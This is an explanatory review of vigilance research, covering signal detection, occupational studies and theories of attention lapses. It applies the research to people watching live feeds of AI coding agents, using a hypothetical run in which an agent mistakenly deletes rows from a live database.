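# Vigilance decrement and out-of-the-loop performance when people watch autonomous AI agents

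## What a person watching an AI agent is asked to do

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little or no instruction between steps. Agents write code, browse the web and run commands, and many show the user each step live. Research on people who watch machines gives two reasons to doubt that a person watching this display can catch a mistake and step in. The first is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals, or respond to them more slowly, as a watch goes on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s with radar operators in mind. The second is the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which people who have only been monitoring automation are at a disadvantage when they must take over from it.

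### A twenty-minute run

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to remove duplicate customer records from a test copy of a database and to fix the import script that created them. The agent takes about 120 actions over twenty minutes. It reads files, searches the code, edits the script, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. In the third minute it opens a settings file that holds two database addresses, one for the test copy and one for the live system. In the fourteenth minute it repeats a deletion command that it ran correctly once before, but this time it uses the live address. The command deletes 4,212 rows and returns no error. The tests still pass because they use the test copy, and six minutes later the agent reports that the duplicates are gone.

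The developer had the display open throughout, and it showed everything they needed to spot the error. But the two addresses appeared eleven minutes before the mistake, and the bad command differed from a good one by a few characters. A new action appeared every ten seconds on average, and 119 of the 120 actions were fine.

Each of those actions is a tool call, which is one action by an agent, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking a button. The whole twenty minutes is a single turn, which lasts from when an agent starts work until it finishes, it stops to ask something, or the user interrupts it. The agent feed is the live display of the agent's tool calls, their results and the agent's commentary.

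Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, notes that "agent" has no agreed definition and defines it as an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions. The definition above is a little narrower, because it also requires the system to work without instruction between steps. This requirement matters here because a system that needed instruction at each step would give people no long stretch of unprompted work to watch. By Anthropic's count, users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, though they don't necessarily watch it for all of that time.

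### How the feed reaches the screen

Ordinary web software sends a request and gets one response back. CopilotKit's *Introducing AG-UI 1.0* explains that agents instead produce text piece by piece, call tools in the middle of a response and start other agents to do part of the work. The program on the user's side has to follow all this as it arrives. AG-UI (Agent-User Interaction Protocol) is an open standard for doing so. CopilotKit announced version 1.0 on 30 September 2026 and names Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle among the standard's adopters.

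Under AG-UI, software on the agent's side turns each thing that happens into a typed event, a small labelled message with fixed fields, and sends the events in order. The application on the user's side displays them. AG-UI's *Events* describes what each type contains. The deletion in the fourteenth minute would produce events of most of the main types.

| Event | What it carries | In the developer's run |
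|---|---|---|
| `RUN_STARTED` | Identifiers for the conversation and the run | A progress indicator appears |
| `TOOL_CALL_START` | The name of the tool and an identifier for the call | "Run command" |
| `TOOL_CALL_ARGS` | A fragment of the arguments, the details passed to the tool | The deletion command fills in, live address included |
| `TOOL_CALL_END` | A mark that the arguments are complete | The whole command is readable |
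| `TOOL_CALL_RESULT` | What the tool returned | "4,212 rows deleted" |
| `TEXT_MESSAGE_CONTENT` | A fragment of the agent's commentary | "Duplicates removed, rerunning the tests" |
| `RUN_FINISHED` | The end of the run and, optionally, how it ended | The agent's closing report stands complete |

Each tool call that returns a result produces all four tool-call events, so 120 such calls produce at least 480 events, not counting the agent's commentary. People watching an agent don't read these events raw; according to AG-UI's *Tool Calls*, part of the working draft for version 1.1, applications typically show each call as a card that names the tool while the arguments fill in.

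The developer can read the complete command only once `TOOL_CALL_END` arrives, and by then, according to AG-UI, the tool's execution is "underway or completed". The event sequence includes no pause for a person to read the command and object. An application can add one, but the developer is then being asked for permission instead of only watching.

The feed also does not flag the bad call. In version 1.0, a streamed result has no field to report that the tool failed. The 1.1 draft adds one, because without it an application could not show the failure until the agent's software resent the message history, usually after the run, which AG-UI calls "too late for anything the user watched happen". The new field would not have helped the developer, because the deletion succeeded and a tool has no way to report that it ran on the wrong database.

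AG-UI's architecture puts everything visible about the agent into this one ordered stream, so the watcher does not see anything the stream leaves out. The stream may carry only a summary of the agent's reasoning, with the full version encrypted so that the user's application can store it but not read it. If the agent had a reason for picking the live address, the developer may not get to read it.

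A run can end in the same ways as a turn. AG-UI's `RUN_FINISHED` event can carry the outcome success, interrupt or cancelled, while a separate event, `RUN_ERROR`, closes a run that failed. An "interrupt" in AG-UI, where the agent pauses for human input, is different from an interruption in Anthropic's usage figures, where the user stops the agent.

### Supervisory control

A developer overseeing a coding agent is doing what engineers call supervisory control, which means instructing an automated system, monitoring it and intervening when needed, instead of doing the task by hand. The idea long predates coding agents and comes from the work of Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, on machines that people operate from a distance.

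An operator on Earth who steers a device on the Moon sees the effect of each movement only after signals have travelled both ways. The operator can cope by moving the device a little, waiting for the picture to catch up and moving it again. Laboratory experiments had exposed the problem of delay by 1965, and it soon appeared on a real mission, with the lunar craft Surveyor. The remedy, as Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, was to give the remote machine a goal instead of steering it, and let it make the small corrections itself using its own sensors. In 1967, Sheridan and William Ferrell reported that this approach helped even without a delay, in tasks where avoiding a collision or a dropped object required faster reactions than a distant human could manage.

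Sheridan compares supervisory control to the relationship between a human supervisor and a human subordinate. The supervisor gives the subordinate goals, constraints, plans and orders. The subordinate reports accomplishments, difficulties and concerns, and sends raw sensory data "as requested". The subordinate need not be far away, or even a machine. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) applied the idea to underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. In 1984 a National Research Council workshop report, Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined it more generally as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control.

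The developer fits that definition well, but differs from Sheridan's supervisor in two ways. First, Sheridan's supervisor asks for raw data when there is a reason to want it, while an agent feed shows every command and result unasked and leaves the person to find any problems. Second, supervisory control relieved the human of split-second corrections because the human was too slow or too far away to make them. Someone who relies on a feed to stop a bad command before it takes effect has to make some of those corrections again.

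Supervision has six functions: planning the task, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. The developer did the first two with one typed request. For the next twenty minutes, the developer only had to monitor the agent, unless a problem came up that needed diagnosis and intervention.

### Watching, approving, reviewing

Monitoring a feed is easily confused with two other ways of overseeing an agent, which make quite different demands on the person. The three differ mostly in whether the person or the agent has to wait for the other.

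A person watching an AI agent work has to keep up with it, because it does not pause for them. Nothing signals which moments need attention, and the agent continues unless the person notices a problem and interrupts.

When a person approves single actions, by contrast, the agent stops before an action, shows a permission prompt, and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. By default, Claude Code does this before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. AG-UI recommends that applications obtain consent before any tool call with side effects and forbids them to present a call as approved when the user did not approve it, but it leaves the form of the exchange to the application. The *Tool calls* page of Agent Client Protocol, another standard for connecting agents to the programs people use, says only that agents may ask for permission.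 With prompts switched on, the developer could have taken as long as they liked to read the deletion command before deciding, but they would also have had a prompt for every other command and edit in the run.

Review of finished work starts after the agent's turn ends. The reviewer sets the pace, and can reread the work and run the code. In software, the reviewer usually reads the diff, a list of the lines that changed. Review comes too late to prevent anything the agent has already done outside the files, and may not reveal it. The missing customers were rows in a database, so the diff for this run would show only a corrected import script.

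One session can contain all three tasks. A developer may approve the first few commands, then let the agent run while paying partial attention to the feed, then read the diff before accepting it. Even so, a result about one task can't be assumed to hold for another. People might be good at finding errors in a diff, where they have time to think and a clear place to look, but miss the same errors in a feed running at six tool calls a minute.

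### Hits, misses and false alarms

In all three tasks, a person has to pick out a few bad items among many harmless ones, and the same terms apply to each task. A hit is a real problem that the person reports or acts on. A miss is a real problem that they let pass. A false alarm is a harmless item that they treat as a problem. The hit rate is the share of real problems that are hits, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that are false alarms.

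The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both necessary, because either can look good on its own. A developer who stopped the agent at every tool call would have a perfect hit rate but get no work done, while one who never stopped it would have no false alarms but would lose the customer records. When problems are rare, even modest caution can cause more needless interruptions than useful ones. A developer who stops at one harmless call in twenty will interrupt the agent needlessly about six times over 119 harmless calls, when only one call needs to be stopped.

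What counts as a hit depends on the task. At a permission prompt, a hit is refusing the action; in a review, it is objecting before anyone relies on the work; and for a watcher, it is interrupting the agent in time. A watcher who notices the wrong address two seconds after the command has run has detected the error too late to stop the command from deleting the rows.

Misses are also hard to count outside an experiment. A researcher who plants errors in a run can check which ones people overlooked, but in everyday use nobody has a list of the errors. A company can count how often users interrupt an agent, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. Common reasons that Anthropic lists include that the agent was slow, that the user wanted to take the next step themselves, and that the requirements had changed.

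### Two questions about the watcher

Anthropic argues that effective oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. For someone who only watches a feed, this requires two things, and either can fail without the other.

The first is how quickly attention to a feed declines. The developer who would have caught the wrong address in the second minute may miss it in the fourteenth, and may be even more likely to miss it late in an afternoon of such runs.

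The second question is whether watching prepares a person to take over. Taking over means switching from monitoring the task to doing it, which includes working out what has gone wrong. Suppose the developer does notice the live address and stops the agent at once. They must then find out which rows were lost, whether a backup exists, whether any later step relied on the damaged data, and what state the half-edited import script is in. An alarm that caught every bad command would settle the first question, but the developer would still have all of this work to do. They would have spent fourteen minutes reading about the task without doing any of it, and it is an empirical question whether that reading leaves them better prepared than a colleague who had not been watching.

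## How detection falls during a long watch

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for the blips that marked German submarines. They had trained extensively and had good reason to do well, but they missed more blips as a watch went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter, the Royal Air Force asked for help from Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem in the laboratory.

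### The clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a plain white clock face that had no marks to judge position by. A black pointer six inches long moved around it in small steps, one every second. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the person watching pressed a key on seeing this signal. Anyone alert to the difference could see it, since an ordinary step was 0.3 inches long and a double jump 0.6 inches, according to *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review for Sandia National Laboratories.

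The longest watch lasted two hours. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives 12 signals (double jumps) in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half hour. Both would be right if each half hour included ten minutes with no signal. At one step a second, these rates work out to about one signal in every 100 to 150 steps.

Detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the session. Other laboratories found similar or larger losses. Of three curves that Jerison and Pickett brought together in 1963, one falls from about 85% hits to about 75%, which means that misses rise from about 15 in every 100 signals to about 25. The other two start around 70% hits and end slightly above 50%.

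In one of Mackworth's variations, people watched for half an hour, rested for half an hour and then watched again, and their performance recovered fully. In another, people watched the clock for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when they were called after an hour and told to try harder. In a third, a second display showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told people beforehand to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference.

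### How soon the loss appears

According to See's summary of the laboratory work, the decline in detection is usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into a session, and at least half of it happens in the first 15 minutes. The developer in the example run let a deletion command through in the fourteenth minute, when a typical laboratory watcher would already have undergone roughly half of the decline.

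These figures come from the psychologist Warren Teichner, who was less confident about them than later writers have been. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. With stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss in detection was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. The loss was larger with moving signals, and Teichner assumed that tired eyes caused the difference. If so, part of the decline on Mackworth's clock had little to do with attention.

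Teichner called the decrement "more presumed than established". Most researchers had not properly measured how well people detected the signal when fresh, so they had no reliable baseline. Many also reported hits in blocks of 10, 20 or 30 minutes, which can hide the steepest part of the decline.

The timing also depends on the display. When Harry Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once, detection declined from the first signal. But Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch, any of which could produce a signal at any moment, and found little or no decline over several hours, though the observers missed many signals throughout. Nobody has a good account of why complexity speeds up the decline in one experiment and removes it in another, which makes it hard to predict what happens with a display as complex as an agent feed.

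People also respond more slowly as a watch goes on. McCormack reported in 1958 that response times to signals rose over 40 to 50 minutes. A late response that may count as a hit in the laboratory can amount to a miss for someone watching an agent.

### Seeing less or reporting less

A watcher's hit rate can fall because they have become worse at telling signals from harmless events, or because they want more evidence before reporting a signal. Signal detection theory separates these causes by taking false alarms into account as well as hits.

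In this theory, every event gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a signal. Harmless events tend to give little and signals tend to give more, but the two overlap. If we plot how often each amount of evidence occurs, we get two bell curves side by side. The observer sets a cut-off and reports everything above it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The response criterion, c, is how far the cut-off lies above or below the midpoint between them. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

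d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Similarly, z(0.85) is 1.036 and z(0.05) is −1.645.

An observer who starts a watch with 85% hits and 5% false alarms has a d′ of 1.036 + 1.645, or 2.68. If the hit rate later falls to 70%, our conclusion depends on the false alarm rate.

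| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Later, if false alarms stay the same | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Later, if false alarms fall too | 70% | about 1.6% | 2.68 | 0.82 |

If false alarms stay at 5%, the observer has lost sensitivity. On See's scale, the task has gone from moderately easy (a d′ of 2.5 to 3.5) to moderately difficult (1.5 to 2.5). The value of c also rises, even though the observer's cut-off has not moved. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the signal and noise curves, and the midpoint shifts as the signal curve moves towards the noise curve.

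If false alarms fall to about 1.6%, d′ is unchanged, so the observer can still tell signals from harmless events as well as before. Only the criterion has changed, from slightly conservative to very conservative (any value above 0 is conservative).

It takes a lot of data to tell whether a developer has become worse at recognising bad commands or has become reluctant to stop the agent. Over the developer's whole run, the false-alarm rates that would distinguish the two, 5% and 1.6%, differ by only about four needless interruptions.

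### Event rate and memory

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the field's first 75 years, describes early experiments with conflicting results about which kind of decline occurs. In 1963 Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch a clock hand that moved steadily and occasionally paused, and d′ fell as the watch went on. In 1965 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory showed people a flash of light every 3.5 seconds, with an occasional brighter flash as the signal, and found no fall in d′. In Mackworth's own experiment with flashes, also published in 1965, d′ fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly, which suggested a reason for the conflicting results.

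Event rate, the number of events the observer has to inspect per minute, affects detection even though the harmless events need no response. If the number of signals stays the same, adding harmless events also makes each event less likely to be a signal, which alone could lower the hit rate. Several researchers therefore kept the share of signals equal at fast and slow rates, and detection still suffered more at the fast rate. When events arrive at regular intervals, people can rest briefly between them. Scerbo and colleagues made the intervals irregular, which removed this chance to rest, and detection got worse. An agent's tool calls also arrive irregularly, since reading a file takes a moment and running a test suite may take minutes.

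Raja Parasuraman added a second factor, memory load, in a 1979 paper. In a simultaneous task, everything the observer needs to decide is present at once, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other. In a successive task, the observer has to compare what is there now with a remembered standard, as when both lights are slightly dimmer than usual. From the studies published up to then, Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only in tasks that were both successive and fast.

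Parasuraman tested how well people detected signals in two listening tasks, with sounds played at either 15 or 30 per minute. In the simultaneous task, each sound was a short burst of noise, and the signal was a tone inside the burst. In the successive task, each sound was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder one. Signals came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice at the fast rate, so they made up the same share of sounds. After each sound, people rated their confidence on a four-step scale. Over three 15-minute blocks, hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, which suggests that people adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Their ability to tell signals from other sounds, measured by d′, fell only in the fast successive condition.

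The experiment with sounds left one doubt, because the simultaneous task also differed in requiring people to pick a signal out of noise. A second experiment used pairs of flashing lights. In one task both lights dimmed, in another only one did, and in a third a small circle appeared inside one of them. Hits fell in all three tasks, but d′ fell only in the first, where people had to remember the normal brightness.

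In 1995 Judi See, who later wrote the Sandia review, published a meta-analysis with colleagues that complicated this explanation. They concluded that sensitivity declines in many situations, including many that are neither fast nor successive. They analyzed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they divided the loss of sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of random variation in the scores. The average effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and the vast majority of conditions showed some loss.

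They also found that the effect of event rate depends on the kind of signal people are monitoring. In successive tasks with sensory signals, such as brightness or loudness, the predicted loss grew from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the highest rate, 60 events per minute. In successive tasks with symbols, such as letters or digits, the predicted loss shrank slightly as the rate increased.

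An agent feed with six tool calls a minute is slow by laboratory standards, so under Parasuraman's rule the watcher should adopt a stricter criterion but lose no sensitivity. But the feed consists of text, and the developer could recognise the live address only by remembering which of two addresses was which. The 1995 analysis gives no reason to think that a slow pace prevents a loss of sensitivity when a task combines symbols with reliance on memory. The comparison is loose. In one of the symbol tasks, people looked for a zero among blurry digits, which is very different from reading shell commands. Laboratory observers also refresh their memory of the standard every few seconds, whereas the developer had seen the two addresses eleven minutes earlier.

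### Whether sensitivity really falls

A serious objection to the meta-analysis is that most vigilance tasks produce hardly any false alarms, and the sensitivity measure d′ cannot be calculated reliably without them. Teichner rejected signal detection measures for vigilance data in 1972, partly for this reason. Thomson, Besner and Smilek made the same point in 2016 and also argued that a stricter criterion for reporting a signal can look exactly like a loss of sensitivity.

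For example, suppose an observer starts with 85% hits and one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, which gives a d′ of 4.13. Hits then fall to 70% only because the criterion has become stricter. If d′ stays the same, false alarms must fall to about one per 6,300 harmless events. A session with 1,000 harmless events in each half can't reveal that change. The researcher will often count one false alarm or none in each half, treat the rate as constant, and calculate that d′ has dropped to 3.61, even though the observer's sensitivity hasn't changed.

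Thomson and colleagues tested whether the decrement is mainly a loss of sensitivity by making false alarms more common. People read a series of words and responded whenever one named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For the second group, some named creatures without four legs, and these lures appeared as often as the targets. When the researchers calculated sensitivity from all the words, it appeared to fall in both groups. When they used only targets and lures, the apparent loss disappeared and the shift in criterion remained. They concluded that the idea of the decrement as mainly a loss of sensitivity "has little basis in empirical fact".

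Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 with theoretical, methodological and procedural objections. *The vigilance decrement* agrees with one of these objections, that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the earlier literature. The older experiments seem to be the best answer to Thomson and colleagues. Most of Jane Mackworth and Taylor's conditions produced plenty of false alarms, and d′ fell even when people had to choose which of several options contained the signal, a procedure that doesn't depend on the criterion. Parasuraman's confidence ratings measured performance at several cut-offs instead of one. A shortage of false alarms doesn't easily explain these results, so Thomson and colleagues have shown that many reported losses of sensitivity are doubtful, but not that sensitivity never falls.

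Jerison and Pickett raised a third possibility in 1963, which is that the watcher may stop attending for a while, by looking away or thinking about something else. Such lapses can look like changes in both sensitivity and criterion, even though neither has changed. If the observer who started with 85% hits and 5% false alarms is now inattentive 18% of the time and performs as before for the rest, hits fall to 70% and false alarms to about 4.1%. The formulas then give a d′ of 2.26 instead of 2.68 and a c of 0.61 instead of 0.30, as if the observer had become both less sensitive and more cautious.

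In 2021, McCarley and Yamani tried to separate three possible causes of the fall in detection: a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, a loss of sensitivity, and lapses of attention. They varied the strength of the signals and plotted how often people reported each strength, early and late in the watch. A stricter criterion shifts the curve towards stronger signals, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top end, because a person who isn't attending misses even the most obvious signal. McCarley and Yamani found good evidence of all three. In 2022, Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same method to data from a large study that had reported a loss of sensitivity, and found that lapses accounted for the change instead.

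The stricter criterion is the best supported of the three explanations. It appears in nearly every kind of task, and the psychologist John Swets found in a 1977 review of the field that it often explained the whole decline in hits. Lapses look increasingly important, although they have been tested far less. A true loss of sensitivity probably occurs in some demanding tasks, but the average of 0.73 is not a reliable measure of its size. When overseeing an agent, a developer with a strict criterion sees the live address, feels a slight doubt and lets it go, while a developer who has lapsed never reads the line.

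### Watches outside the laboratory

It is less clear how often the decrement appears in real jobs. Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer (2026), in *The dangers of occupational vigilance*, searched several databases for empirical studies of vigilance at work and found twelve. The studies covered the military, healthcare, nuclear operations, air traffic control and lifeguarding, but not software development. Performance declined consistently, usually within 5 to 15 minutes, which is at least as fast as in the classic experiments. But twelve studies is very few after more than 75 years of research, and many of them simulated the job in a laboratory.

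Sharpe and colleagues also report large effects, with partial eta squared often above 0.7. This statistic excludes variation from an experiment's other factors and, where researchers test the same people repeatedly, usually excludes stable differences between those people too. An effect can therefore score above 0.7 and still account for a modest part of all the variation. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, overstate what these values show when they conclude that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance.

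The most realistic test that See describes gives a weaker result. In 1995 Pigeau and colleagues studied operators at NORAD, the North American air defence command, who identify aircraft entering Canadian airspace. The researchers added simulated aircraft tracks that looked exactly like real ones to the live air picture, so they knew what there was to find. Overall, detection did not decline with time on task. It declined only on the midnight shift, from midnight to 7 a.m. See considers this entirely consistent with the laboratory findings, which seems generous, since operators on the other shifts showed no decrement.

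Other studies come closer to the laboratory pattern, but most of them measured something other than hits on the job:

- Donald and Donald (2011) had 42 professional security-camera operators watch 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants. About 23% lost concentration in the first half hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third.
- Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2013) put 30 ships' officers on four-hour watches in a realistic bridge simulator. The officers were slower and had more lapses at the end of every watch, but on a separate vigilance test, not in steering the ship or spotting traffic.
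- Johnson and McMenemy (1989) had soldiers spend three hours on simulated sentry duty, watching for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. The soldiers took longer to detect targets as time went on, and the researchers suggested limiting such duty to an hour or less.

Workplace evidence therefore supports a decrement in many monitoring jobs, but it doesn't provide a percentage that can be applied to a new job. Laboratory tasks differ from most work in ways that could matter. They typically use simple static displays and a single type of target, and the observer only has to press a key. Mumaw and colleagues, who studied nuclear power plant operators, argue that experienced staff can compensate by using their knowledge of the situation and of procedures, a point Sharpe, Horne and Blacker acknowledge. In a study of lifeguards, however, detection began to decline as early as five minutes into the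 watch, and experience affected the size of the decline but did not eliminate it.

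## Why attention lapses: competing explanations

Psychologists still disagree about why detection falls during a long watch, and the right remedy depends on the cause. A developer who has run out of some mental resource needs a rest, while one who is bored may need a more demanding feed or a better reason to read it.

### Watching as hard work

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that watching for signals is demanding. Researchers had long assumed that people missed signals because the task was undemanding and left them under-aroused. People rate vigilance tasks as mentally demanding and finish them less engaged and more distressed than they began, especially when the tasks are difficult. According to the resource-depletion account, watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the brain can replenish it.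 Helton and Russell (2015) specify that these are particular executive resources, which people use to direct their own thinking, and not a general reserve of willpower.

The best evidence for depletion is that performance often declines more steeply when the task is harder, for example when signals are faint or people have to rely on memory. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the competing theories, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) add that lost sleep makes the decline worse. The ratings of workload and stress are weaker evidence. Grier et al. (2003) read them as a sign of dwindling resources rather than falling arousal, but a task can feel exhausting without depleting any resource.

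The main difficulty for depletion theories is that nobody has established what the resource is. Candidates include glucose, the brain's fuel, and glycogen, which the brain's support cells hold in reserve for short bursts of effort, but Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that researchers have yet to show that either causes the decrement. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) note in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* that activity in brain regions involved in attention falls as performance declines, but it would also fall if the person had turned their attention elsewhere. Fraulini et al. (2017) describe depletion theories as explaining a decline in sensitivity, so the theories explain less of the decrement if much of it comes from a stricter criterion or from lapses.

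### Watching as too little work

In the 1990s Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and colleagues reversed the usual vigilance test with their Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which people press a key for almost every item and hold back only when a rare target appears. Pressing soon becomes automatic, and people press when they shouldn't. On this mindlessness account, monotony lets people carry on without really attending to what they are doing.

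The task is more like approving permission prompts than watching a feed. A user who allows 119 harmless actions presses the same key 119 times and has to stop at the one harmful action, whereas someone watching a feed does nothing until something looks wrong. Some researchers also think that errors on this task mostly come from trading accuracy for speed, so its results may not apply to ordinary monitoring.

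Studies of other tasks also support the underload explanation. Hemmerich and colleagues cite some in which people did worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks at once, and others in which a more varied or engaging task improved detection. But mindlessness explains low detection throughout a watch better than it explains a progressive fall. It also fits poorly with the high workload ratings. Sharpe and Tyndall object in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that performance also declines in complex tasks that people can't do automatically.

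Both explanations could be right if people watch best at some middle level of demand. In one study that Hemmerich and colleagues describe, performance declined markedly under low and high mental load but not under intermediate load, though later work has not always reproduced this. The idea is hard to refute unless researchers say in advance whether a task's demand is low, intermediate or high, because otherwise they can explain any decline by calling the task too easy or too hard.

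### Wandering thoughts and weakening control

David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek proposed a different compromise in 2015, the resource-control account. On their view, mental resources stay constant during a watch, and the mind wanders by default. Executive control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and hold off other thoughts, keeps those resources on the task. This control weakens with time, so the developer has as many resources in the fourteenth minute as in the second but uses more of them on unrelated thoughts.

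Mind wandering and errors rise together. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, had 310 students do a ten-minute online version of Robertson's task. The students pressed a key for every digit except 3, and the researchers interrupted them 15 times to ask how far their attention had drifted. Between the first and last thirds of the task, accuracy fell by about 7% and the average drift rating rose from 1.44 to 1.82 on a five-point scale. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (the correlation was −0.48). The link is fairly strong, but it doesn't show which came first, and even at the end most students reported being largely on task.

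The evidence is weaker for the more specific claim that weakening control causes the decline. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, reanalysed data from 617 people who took a 33-minute test. Most of the time, participants judged which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows on either side. People respond more slowly when the neighbouring arrows point the other way, and the size of this slowdown measures executive control. Occasionally, the middle arrow was noticeably too high or too low, and participants had to report it.

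As the account predicts, conflicting arrows interfered more with people's performance as the test went on, and hits fell. But the correlation between the two changes was only −0.14, so one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Hits also fell among people whose control had not declined. The measure of change in control was unreliable, which tends to hide a real correlation, so the true link may be stronger. Two earlier tests did not support the account. In one, people showed no loss of control over time. In the other, tiring people's executive control before a watch made no difference to their performance during it.

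### Something better to do

Resource control also does not explain why control should weaken if nothing runs out. Robert Kurzban and colleagues offered a possible reason in their 2013 paper, *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*. They treat the feeling of effort as the result of weighing a task's benefits against those of the alternatives. The mental systems used for a demanding task can do only a few things at once, so using them for one task means giving up others. When the alternatives become worth more than monitoring, monitoring starts to feel effortful and people shift their attention, often without deciding to.

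If attention lapses because watching no longer seems worth the effort, a reward should restore it without a rest. Hopstaken and colleagues had people work for two hours, and their performance and pupil responses to each item declined. Both recovered when the researchers then offered a reward. In a similar study by Reteig and colleagues, unexpected money after an hour reversed only part of the decline.

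Esterman and colleagues designed a test that better distinguishes depletion from opportunity cost. Their participants saw photographs of cities and mountains that changed about every 0.8 seconds, and pressed a key for each city but not for the mountains. Everyone began with $18. In one version, each press for a mountain cost 25 cents, so the amount at stake shrank. In the other, pressing for one particular mountain, marked with a green outline, would cost the whole $18. Participants believed this mountain could appear at any moment, but it always appeared after ten minutes, so the stake stayed constant until then. Depletion predicts a decline in performance in both versions, while opportunity cost predicts little or none in the second.

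With small losses, d′ fell by 0.08 a minute. With the single large loss, it fell by only 0.01, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. That result held in three groups of 18 who had already done the task once. Among people new to the task, one group declined by about 0.1 a minute despite the large stake, and another showed no clear decline. Practice therefore seems to matter as well as the stake, and the opportunity-cost account does not obviously predict an effect of practice. The developer also faces a single large loss but, unlike Esterman's participants, does not know for certain that it is coming.

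Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested the same disagreement using feedback instead of money. Students watched for a zero among ordinary and backward Ds, each flashed for 40 milliseconds. Everyone got a ten-second break after each block of trials, and half were also told their accuracy on that block. Under the depletion account, feedback might make people try harder throughout, but it shouldn't restore the depleted resource. The account therefore predicts that feedback will improve overall performance without changing the rate of decline.

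Among 595 students on a nine-minute task, sensitivity fell by 0.60 standard deviations without feedback and hardly at all with it. The difference was this large partly because the feedback group improved after the first block. Measured from the second block, sensitivity fell by 0.50 without feedback and 0.27 with it. In an 18-minute version with 99 students, the declines were 1.09 and 0.40. But a third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no effect of feedback. Robison and colleagues then compared the samples and found that feedback helped most among students who scored lower on reasoning tests. This is a plausible explanation for the third result but does not establish it, because the analysis was unplanned and the laboratory differed as well as the students.

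Robison and colleagues suspect that people often don't notice their own decline and that feedback makes them aware of it. Someone watching an agent gets no such feedback, because nobody knows which errors they have missed. Depletion could still explain the benefit of feedback if performance suffers only once resources fall below some threshold and feedback keeps people above it for longer.

### A watch that someone else imposed

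Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, attributes the vigilance decrement to the task rather than the watcher. When someone else requires a person to watch a poor display for a fixed time, the person adapts sensibly by putting less effort into it. Hancock calls the decrement "iatrogenic", a term for illness caused by medical treatment, and holds designers responsible for fixing it. On this view, the stress of a long watch comes partly from having to keep attending under conditions someone else has set.

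Hemmerich and colleagues reply that detection also declines outside the laboratory, in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. This is good evidence that the decrement is not only a laboratory artefact. But it doesn't settle Hancock's larger point, because designers or employers impose those watches too. Watches that people control would provide better evidence. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study in which people did better when they set the pace themselves, and another in which mammogram readers' sensitivity did not fall over time. But mammogram readers also know that a miss could be fatal, so control over the pace may not explain their steady performance.

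People choose to use an agent but not how fast it works. On Hancock's account, attention should therefore lapse more when they watch a feed than when they review a diff, where they can slow down or stop. The account lacks a mechanism, and it does not specify how much freedom a watcher needs or how quickly detection should fall without it.

### Whether the limit is biological

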